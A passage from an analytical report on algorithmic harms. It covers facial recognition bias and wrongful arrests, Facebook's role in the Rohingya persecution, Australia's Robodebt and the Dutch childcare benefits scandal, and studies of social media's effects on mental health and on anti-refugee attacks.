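At a match threshold of 0.9, the software returned no wrong faces for anyone, but it missed about 8 percent of the people it should have found. At 0.8 it found 99 percent of them, but searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a wrong face 9.9 percent of the time. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true figure could easily be 5 or 15 percent. The gap in error rates between Black and white women is still far too large to be chance.

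These searches put the people in the stored photographs at risk, though they may know nothing about the crime. The laboratory therefore also estimated whose faces would wrongly come up if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would be only 29 percent of the wrong faces at the top of the list, though they made up about 69 percent of arrests. Asian men would be 27 percent, with 7 percent of arrests, and Black women 9 percent, with 1 percent of arrests. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would be 37 percent of the wrong faces. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's own bias.

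British police chose to return to a less fair face recognition threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The change cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025), the deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said that nobody had told the office about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

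This episode fits the theories about organized and unorganized groups fairly well. Police forces had a national council that could act on their complaint within weeks, while the people in the custody photographs didn't know they had anything to complain about. The police had a reason to complain, since lost leads can mean unsolved crimes. However, if the thresholds were close to those in the laboratory's test, raising them should have lost only a small share of correct matches in good photographs. Many of the missing leads may therefore have been matches to the wrong people, although others could have been correct matches lost because of poor camera footage.

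The harm from these searches is also hard to measure. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from them. Nobody has counted the people police questioned after a false match.

The police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and the company says later versions significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, lists continued use of old algorithms as a risk in his 2026 slides. In this case the police were late to upgrade partly because purchasing was slow, and a new law on bias might not have changed that.

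The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and custody photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the software found every person who was there and returned no wrong faces, whatever the group. At a much stricter threshold, it found Black women less often than Black men.

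A perfect laboratory result doesn't guarantee good results in police searches, because the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. The Florida system that picked out Dillon also runs Idemia algorithms, though perhaps older ones, and the police gave it grainy surveillance pictures.

The POST briefing, from the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 from London's live cameras, which scan crowds in real time, were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police held him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was.

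A University of Cambridge study published in March 2026 found that Essex's live face recognition cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, according to Computer Weekly. Matt Bland, a criminologist on the study, said that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Essex Police paused the cameras after the study (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The force's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) stresses that neither the Cambridge test nor one by the National Physical Laboratory found excessive false identifications. A test of false identifications alone would not have caught the problem that led to the pause. The national laboratory's results for the software, in Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness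 and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, showed no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it considered.

### Fourteen names, and why other counts differ

By spring 2026, Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, could name fourteen people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on an incorrect face recognition result.

| Person | Police involved | Arrest |
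|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland departments | June 2021 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia police, on a Louisiana warrant | November 2022 |
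| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | August 2024 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | US Marshals, on a Fargo, North Dakota, warrant | July 2025 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 |

Other totals range from eight to fifteen. A Washington Post investigation of January 2025 found at least eight, according to *Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The Federation of American Scientists gives at least nine as of March 2026. That is probably an older tally, since the ACLU named fourteen people a few weeks later, all arrested by August 2025. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth victim when he sued in June 2026, but he was already one of the ACLU's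 fourteen.

Two men missing from the ACLU's list bring the number of known cases from fourteen to sixteen. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau, one of the Post's eight, for three days over check fraud in 2024, and police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky. Francisco Arteaga might be a seventeenth case. He spent four years in detention in New Jersey after what the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* describes as a misidentification.

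Even basic details vary between sources. CBS News gives Dillon's first name as Richard and dates his arrest to 2023, while the ACLU, which represents him, gives Robert and August 2024. These differences hardly affect the overall picture, but they show that nobody keeps an official register.

### Two arrests

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a security camera picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph.

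Yu and Wessler describe how less was disclosed about the source of that lead at each step. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that face recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the Montgomery County case. The detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought the two women looked alike and applied for warrants without telling the court about the software. One of the frauds involved a check made out to a name unconnected with the accounts. Nobody looked into that name or checked whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

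She found out in June 2021, when she joined her daughter on a food delivery to a military base and the guards at the gate ran her identification. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. After prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in mid-December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone and no money. She lost her job because of the arrest.

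Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who lived in the area, in January 2020 after applying face recognition to a store's surveillance video of a theft more than a year earlier. There were no eyewitnesses, so police showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs, even though the footage was poor and a shadow covered the thief's face. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police did not check his alibi. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work." Williams later said, "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car." He sued, and the settlement changed how Detroit may use face recognition searches.

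In both cases, the person who seemed to confirm the software's result did not do so independently. The software looks for the stored face that most resembles the suspect, so an innocent person it returns will often be a good lookalike. Police then place that face among others chosen with less care for resemblance, and a witness naturally picks the lookalike. The detective's two apparent pieces of evidence, the search and the witness, both depend on the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

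The federation is less confident than some commentators that requiring police to confirm a match before acting on it would solve this problem. The software's mistakes tend to come from difficult pictures, on which people also make mistakes, and people are generally worse at recognizing faces of other races. Written rules can also fail. New York's police treat a match only as a lead and send searches through a special unit, yet officers arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim described. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records, DNA or fingerprints, is a better safeguard. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results.

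### What a regulator found at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, ordered them out, called the police or searched them, and one of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. In December 2023 the FTC barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

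The FTC blamed Rite Aid for much of the harm in a complaint that was never tested at trial. It alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it, loaded low-quality pictures into the collection, didn't teach employees that alerts could be wrong, and kept no count of false alerts. The FTC also said the company installed the system mostly in neighborhoods that were disproportionately non-white. With the cameras placed there, even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every race would have produced more false alerts for Black and Asian customers, because more of them walked past the cameras.

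The Rite Aid case also suggests what a public list of arrests can miss. A regulator that could demand the company's records reported thousands of false matches at that one retailer. American police departments search much larger collections of photos, but the public count of wrongful arrests from face recognition, which comes from lawyers and reporters, is under twenty.

### Why most of the known victims are Black

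Yu and Wessler report that most of the people on their list are Black. They also note several white victims, including Kimberlee Williams, and the sources describe Dillon and Angela Lipps as white too. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), marshals arrested Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She was accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent almost six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

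Algorithm error is one plausible reason for the racial pattern. Many algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces, and the older ones, which police were using during the earlier arrests, were probably worse. But algorithm error alone doesn't explain the ACLU's list well. The same tests show more false matches for women than for men, by a factor of about 4.6 among the ten leading one-to-one systems, and in the British test Black women had far more false matches than Black men. Yet the list includes only three women, fewer than one would expect if algorithm error decided who was arrested.

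The obvious explanation for the scarcity of women is that police mostly search for men. The same reasoning applies to race. If Black people are a larger share of the suspects police search for, or of the mugshots in the collection, more of them will be falsely matched even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Earlier differences in policing would then carry over into the new tool, which would fit the rival explanation about older inequalities. But unequal policing and unequal error rates also strengthen each other, since a high false match rate does the most damage when police search for a group often and store many of its faces.

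Police choices after the search seem to matter whatever the suspect's race. Officers failed to check whether Kimberlee Williams, Dillon or Lipps could have been near the crime. They made the same mistake with Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested over a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Three of these four people are white, which suggests that careless investigation alone is enough to put an innocent person in jail. These cases don't show whether police are equally careless with everyone, and no one has published a comparison of how often officers looked for other evidence when the match was Black and when it was white.

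Finally, the list includes only people who found out that face recognition had led police to them. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024 that led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, and fewer than 7 percent of the defendants learned that the technology had been used. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it. If one in a hundred of those was a mistake, that would be about 29 mistaken arrests, more than all the known cases in the country. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could be much lower.

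This selection effect probably also favors people who, like Osorio, have unusually good alibis. Four of the fourteen lived far from the crime, which made their innocence easy to prove. Kimberlee Williams had an excellent alibi and the support of a national legal organization, but her case still took almost five years to appear on the list.

This could bias the racial share in either direction. Poor defendants may be less likely to discover the search, which would hide some Black victims. But reporters and civil rights lawyers have looked especially hard for cases that illustrate racial bias, which would make Black victims easier to find. The recent white cases could mean that police now use the software on more kinds of people, or only that more lawyers are asking about it.

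The available evidence shows that some police systems have been much more likely to return a wrong Black or Asian face than a wrong white one, and that British forces kept using such a system after learning this. It does not yet show whether Black Americans face a higher risk of wrongful arrest per search. Police departments could answer that question by publishing the number of searches, resulting arrests and wrong matches for each group. The Federation of American Scientists already recommends that agencies publish much of this data.

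## Official inquiries: Myanmar and automated welfare debts

Few people can demand a police department's search records, which is one reason so few wrongful arrests are known. An official inquiry can sometimes get such records and question the people who wrote them, and so establish when an organization learned of a harm and what it did next. Error rates and victim counts cannot show this. Official inquiries have examined Facebook's part in the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and government systems in Australia and the Netherlands that demanded money people did not owe.

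How much an inquiry can establish depends on its powers. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare payments, issued 380 notices demanding information or documents. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023). For *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), a parliamentary committee took evidence under oath and questioned the prime minister.

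Nobody had comparable powers over Facebook or the Myanmar military. A UN mission interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses, but Myanmar refused to let it into the country. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy, which relied partly on information Facebook supplied. Amnesty International later drew on interviews and on internal Facebook documents that a former employee had leaked.

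### The killings in Rakhine

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of mostly Buddhist Myanmar. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes how successive governments left most of them without citizenship and restricted their travel, marriages and schooling. They could vote in 2010, but the authorities took away their right to vote before the 2015 elections.

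On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve people. Within hours, soldiers began burning Rohingya villages across northern Rakhine, shooting the inhabitants and raping women and girls. By mid-August 2018, nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The UN fact-finding mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Satellite images and witness accounts showed that at least 392 villages, 40 percent of all settlements in the area, had been wholly or partly destroyed.

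The mission concluded that the military had planned much of this. The military had flown in extra troops in early August, before the attacks to which it was supposedly responding. The mission called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. An army that had prepared its campaign might have carried it out without social media, and any account of Facebook's part has to allow for that.

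### Five years of warnings

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) received repeated warnings that hatred on its platform could lead to mass violence. The fullest accounts are Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) and *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), a collective statement by Myanmar digital rights activists. The two are not independent, since Amnesty interviewed some of the same activists and used their notes. However, they give dates and named participants for the meetings with the company, which has not denied that the meetings took place.

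| Period | What the company heard | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Activist Htaike Htaike Aung raises hate speech with executives at conferences in Baku and Bali; journalist Aela Callan warns a vice president at headquarters | Does not answer the activists' emails; refers Callan to a team that works on bullying |
| 2014 | Activists brief staff; a false rape accusation on Facebook sets off riots in Mandalay that kill two people, and the government blocks the site | Translates its reporting tool; supplies stickers with peaceful messages |
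| 2015 | Academic Matt Schissler tells staff that genocide is possible; David Madden, who runs a technology center in Yangon, compares Facebook to radio in Rwanda | Publishes its rules in Burmese |
| 2016 | The army attacks Rohingya villages in October; an activist gives a "stark warning" in November | Has by then started paying Myanmar publishers for popular articles |
| 2017 | Madden repeats the Rwanda comparison in January; in June activists ask for a faster way to report emergencies | Advises them to use the ordinary reporting tool as well |

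The company had very few people who could read reports written in Burmese. According to the activists, it had one Burmese-language reviewer in May 2014, two by February 2015 and four by the November 2015 elections, when Myanmar had 7.5 million users, or almost 1.9 million per reviewer. Amnesty cites an investigation that found only five in April 2018, when there were 18 million users, or 3.6 million per reviewer. Two months later, the company told US legislators that it had added "dozens more" over the previous two years. It has never published the number it had during the killings, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

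The UN mission itself struggled to get Facebook to remove a dangerous post. The post attacked a human rights defender suspected of helping the mission, and commenters called for him to be killed. The mission reported it four times, and each time the company answered that it broke no specific rule. A contact at Facebook got it removed several weeks later, after users had shared it more than 1,000 times, and the mission found at least 16 copies still online months afterward. Ordinary users presumably had less success. One Rohingya educator told Amnesty that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 and that the company never acted.

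In June 2017 a Facebook manager told activists that the company reviewed reports within six hours on average. The activists' own data later showed a median closer to 48 hours among reports that were reviewed at all, long enough for a post to reach much of the country.

### What the ranking system promoted

Few of the people harmed could have protected themselves by leaving Facebook, because the threat came from what neighbors and soldiers read there. The UN mission wrote that "for most users Facebook is the Internet." Facebook also chose which posts each user saw first.

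Facebook's feed gives each post a score that depends partly on how likely the user is to react to it, comment on it or share it. According to an internal memo from December 2019 quoted by Amnesty, even a comment from someone who hates a post can raise its score. Myanmar activists thought they had seen the same thing in 2014, after they asked people to put the peaceful stickers on hateful posts. They noticed that the posts then became more popular, apparently because the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest.

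In 2016 Facebook brought Instant Articles to Myanmar, a program that paid publishers according to how much attention their articles received. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate media. Two were in 2017, and none were in 2018. Clickbait sites took their place, and many of them spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. The program probably contributed to the change, though a sudden influx of new users and the violence of October 2016 could also have favored sensational pages.

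The best direct evidence comes from 2020, when Facebook's staff looked into a video by Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against the Rohingya, whom the company had banned two years earlier. They found that over 70 percent of the video's views came from the feature that automatically plays a recommended video after the last one ends. Facebook then introduced a measure to stop this automatic playing in Myanmar, which shows that it could change the system for a single country.

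### How much of Facebook's part is proved

The record shows that the military and Buddhist nationalist groups used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company knew about the danger but did little before 2018. In September 2017, Myanmar's commander-in-chief posted on his own page that the country had no Rohingya race. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by a later UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined posts on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 to trace the military's role in spreading anti-Rohingya material.

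Amnesty goes further and concludes that Facebook's ranking "substantially contributed" to the harm. It infers this from several kinds of evidence, none of which measures what the ranking did in Myanmar in 2017. The internal documents mostly date from 2019 and 2020. One from 2016 found that Facebook's recommendations accounted for 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups, but Amnesty presents it in connection with German political groups. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN mission, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. Amnesty's inference is reasonable, since the system presumably worked much the same way in Myanmar as elsewhere, but the size of the effect is unknown.

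The link between posts and killings is also uncertain, though it is clearest for smaller incidents. The Mandalay riots followed a specific false post, and in September 2017 mobs attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns after messages warned of planned violence. Those messages went from person to person on Messenger, Facebook's chat service, so better ranking of the feed would not have stopped them. Victoire Rio, an activist who repeatedly warned the company, thinks it is difficult to connect the massacres in Rakhine to individual posts, but argues that years of propaganda on Facebook made the public support the army's campaign.

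The UN mission described the link between hate speech and violence as "more than circumstantial" and asked for an independent study of its extent. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told the Human Rights Council in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role," as TIME reported. The mission's final report used a weaker word, "significant."

Researchers have sometimes measured the effect of hate media on violence. Amnesty cites a study of the Rwandan genocide that compared villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred with villages that could not, and found 65 to 77 percent more killings where the signal reached. None of the inquiries had a comparable measurement for Myanmar. Facebook might have been able to supply some of the data needed, but the UN mission regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech by country.

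Facebook paid for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), although BSR kept control of the text. The assessment relied on two visits to Myanmar, conversations with about 60 people there and interviews with Facebook employees. BSR stated that it was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission, and that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the report "anodyne" and objected that news outlets had treated it as an admission of guilt. Amnesty points out that the report's section on discrimination never mentions the Rohingya.

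In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) admitted on Facebook's behalf that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and said the company had since invested heavily in people and technology. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year. The company also banned the commander-in-chief and other officers. When Amnesty asked in 2022 what the company had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company replied that it could not discuss that period because of pending lawsuits.

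Activists credit the company with real improvements, including hiring staff who know Myanmar, but hate speech remains a problem. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that contained hate speech that international law allows or requires governments to restrict.

It is less clear that faster legislation would have helped. BSR found that Myanmar already had vague laws on online speech, which officials could use to prosecute Facebook users. The government that would have written a new rule was taking part in the persecution of the Rohingya. A rule protecting them would have had to come from another country, most likely the United States, where they also had no vote.

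### Robodebt: how averaging created a debt

Australia pays many welfare benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 the government compared these payments with yearly income figures from the tax office. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it assumed the person had earned the fortnightly average of the yearly total in each fortnight.

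This example uses invented round numbers and a simplified benefit rule. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. Under the rule, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

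| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted | $0 | $1,000 ($26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Benefit taken away | $0 | $450 (half of $900) |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| "Debt" over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It can also miss a real overpayment. A man who earns $200 every second fortnight and nothing in between should lose $50 of benefit each time he works, but his average is $100, so the calculation shows no reduction. People who moved in and out of work during the year were the most likely to receive false debts, and such people often need unemployment benefits.

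The robodebt scheme ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of at most about A$4,300 each. The commission wrote in its report that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money," as extracted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

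Robodebt used no machine learning, though it often comes up in discussions of AI. Its calculation was simple division, which a clerk could have done by hand. Automation mattered because it let the government send hundreds of thousands of demands without anyone looking closely at each case. A law that defined AI as software that learns from data, and covered only AI, might not have applied to Robodebt.

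No new law was needed. The commission found that the scheme did not comply with the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. As in Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest in Kentucky, officials did not follow an existing rule. Amy Schneider of Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centers, writes that the report shows the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with the law (Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Only an inquiry that can read internal documents is likely to establish this, because the amounts charged would look the same if officials had made an honest mistake.

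Several institutions could have stopped the scheme, but it continued for more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted part of its report to the government's lawyers, the tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions, the Ombudsman who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and the privacy regulator. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, and the prime minister apologized. Schneider also notes that the report draws attention to stigma against people on welfare. This fits James Q. Wilson's suggestion that reformers need a sympathetic victim.

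### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands helps working families pay for childcare through a tax allowance, and parents pay part of the bill themselves. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times (2020). It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already received.

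These debts were so large because the tax authority demanded full repayment. If a mother received €10,000 in a year and paid €100 less than her share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000, although a proportionate correction would have been close to €100. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that some families owed tens of thousands of euros and could not appeal or apply for debt relief. According to the Associated Press, the inquiry found that even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could start a fraud investigation.

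The victims were thousands of working parents. NL Times reports that the tax authority treated dual nationality as a ground for suspicion, so parents who made the same mistake did not all face the same risk of investigation. If officials found an error, the strict repayment policy determined how much the family owed. Parliament later took up the separate question of whether officials had deliberately targeted ethnic minorities.

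NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that authorities removed hundreds of children from their homes because of the scandal. Debts on that scale could easily break up a household, but some of these families may have lost their children partly for other reasons.

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch scheme cannot be explained simply as officials ignoring the law. Members of parliament had supported tougher action against fraud, and the 2020 inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The Council of State, one of the country's highest courts, later said that for a long time it did not know repayment was ruining families. The tax authority had always said it would arrange payment plans. Bart Jan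 van Ettekoven, who heads the court's administrative law division, told a parliamentary committee under oath that "we were told a different story than actually happened" (NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023)).

About eight years passed between the start of the harsh policy and the inquiry's report. Renske Leijten, one of the two members of parliament who campaigned most prominently for the parents, told *DutchNews.nl* (2020) that officials had systematically missed the warning signs. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law," 2024), covered fraud policy in general.

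### Voice in the three cases

The entries below are rough judgments on the five tests of political voice.

| Group | Vote | Money | Organization | Courts | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya in Myanmar | Lost before 2015 | Almost none | Weak; activists elsewhere in the country spoke up | No effective ones at home | Often hostile at home, wide abroad after August 2017 |
| Australians with Robodebts | Yes | Usually little | Legal centers | Yes, including a class action | Yes, with little effect at first |
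| Dutch parents | Mostly yes | Little after the debts arrived | Two members of parliament took up their cause | Yes, but judges accepted the tax authority's account | Strong by 2020 |

People who could vote did not get an inquiry sooner. The UN Human Rights Council created its Myanmar mission in March 2017, less than five years after the first recorded warning to Facebook. Australians waited seven years from the start of Robodebt for a royal commission, and Dutch parents waited about as long for an inquiry. The Rohingya inquiry probably came sooner because soldiers had already driven 87,000 people into Bangladesh in the violence of late 2016, whereas neither welfare scandal had a single event so dramatic.

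Votes and courts seem to have mattered more for ending the harm. The Australian government withdrew the debts, and the Dutch cabinet resigned. The Rohingya had no such power over Myanmar's government or Facebook, and Facebook turned down their request for a $1 million education project. Their advocates had surprisingly good access to the company, including several meetings at its California headquarters, but they could not vote out its regulators, and its user numbers in Myanmar kept growing. A former employee told Amnesty that staff treated deaths in Myanmar as less important than far fewer deaths in Britain. This is one anonymous person's impression, and testing it properly would require figures on reviewers per user in each country.

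The welfare cases also lack a comparison group. Robodebt charged only people who had received benefits, so the commission could not show whether a similar scheme aimed at wealthy taxpayers would have ended sooner. It plausibly would have, because wealthy people can hire lawyers as soon as a demand arrives.

Inquiries happen only where someone forces them. Australia reserves royal commissions for exceptional circumstances, according to Barwon Community Legal Service. The government set up the one on Robodebt in August 2022, nearly three years after the scheme had ended. The Dutch inquiry followed years of pressure from Leijten and her colleague Pieter Omtzigt. In Myanmar, the authorities had set up eight commissions or boards on Rakhine since 2012. The UN mission found that none was impartial and that none, to its knowledge, had led to a prosecution for serious abuses. The mission existed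 because the governments on the UN Human Rights Council agreed to set it up.

This kind of evidence will therefore miss people who have no campaigning legislator, class action or foreign governments on their side. The UN mission looked partly for such people. It examined abuses in two northern states, Kachin and Shan, where the people it consulted thought the world was ignoring them, and found similar patterns of killing, rape and forced labor by the army. Most inquiries have a narrower task that someone else has already judged important.

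## Social media: natural experiments and population studies

Researchers can compare large groups of people who had more or less contact with a platform to look for harm before anyone demands an inquiry. They can then estimate the platform's effect on everyone in those groups, including people who never complained or hired a lawyer. The inquiries into Myanmar made no such comparison.

Some of these studies are natural experiments, which use an accident of timing or place much as a trial uses random assignment. Most report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people usually differ from one another. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

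### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before it admitted the general public in September 2006. Until then, students generally needed an email address from a college that already had access. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey.

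Their method compares changes over time. Suppose that, at one college, 25 of every 100 students show signs of depression before Facebook arrives and 28 do afterwards. At a second college, which has no Facebook in either period, the number rises from 24 to 25. That rise of one percentage point reflects whatever was affecting students everywhere, so the estimated effect of Facebook is two percentage points. The estimate is right only if the first college would have changed by the same amount as the second without Facebook. Selective colleges got access earlier, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. But the calculation removes any constant difference between colleges, and the colleges showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived.

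Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the middle student to about 53rd place out of 100. By the researchers' estimate, that is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. It is equivalent to depression rising from 25 students in 100 to 27. The effect grew with time, and five semesters of access raised a student's chance of a depression diagnosis by around a third.

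The researchers think students were comparing themselves unfavorably with their peers. After Facebook arrived, students came to believe that others drank more, although reported drinking hardly changed. Facebook may instead have made students more willing to admit to mental illness, but they did not skip fewer of the survey's sensitive questions, and reports of eating disorders, which also carry a stigma, did not rise.

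The main weakness is the age of the evidence. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the early site had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, yet the US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people cited the study by Braghieri and his colleagues. They suspect that ranked feeds and smartphones made things worse, but accept that their data cannot show the effect of later features.

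Eighteen years passed between Facebook's launch and the publication of this estimate. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account. The delay is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examines whether hostile material on Facebook led to more attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million arrived in 2015 and 2016. It covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and February 2017, including 225 cases of arson and 534 assaults.

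A study of attacks on refugees in Germany counted posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, in each of 111 weeks. It also measured the share of the population active on that page in each of 4,466 municipalities. Attacks rose in weeks with many such posts, and they rose more in places where a larger share of people used the page.

To illustrate the size of the effect, the researchers compared Bochum and Hannover, two cities that differ by about one standard deviation in AfD page users. Between a week with few posts and a week with many, attacks would rise by 0.013 more per 10,000 asylum seekers in the city with more users. This difference is 35 percent of the average weekly rate. Over a year, it would add about 0.7 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers to an average of about two.

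Müller and Schwarz found that the AfD's share of the vote did not predict the extra attacks once they accounted for Facebook users. This is evidence against the explanation that places with many AfD followers are just more hostile to refugees. They got a similar result when they measured Facebook use by activity on the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular across Germany.

The study's strongest test used internet and Facebook outages. In 313 cases where a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, the link between posts and attacks disappeared, and attacks were about 70 percent below average. In the eight weeks when Facebook had a major outage, attacks were about 40 percent below average.

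The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, which is estimated from few events. The average municipality had only 0.007 incidents a week, so 313 outage weeks would normally contain about two, and one or two attacks more or less could change the estimate a lot. The result held when the researchers used a broader measure that covered more than 1,200 outage weeks. It was also stronger than 97 percent of the results they got by treating 313 randomly chosen cases as outages.

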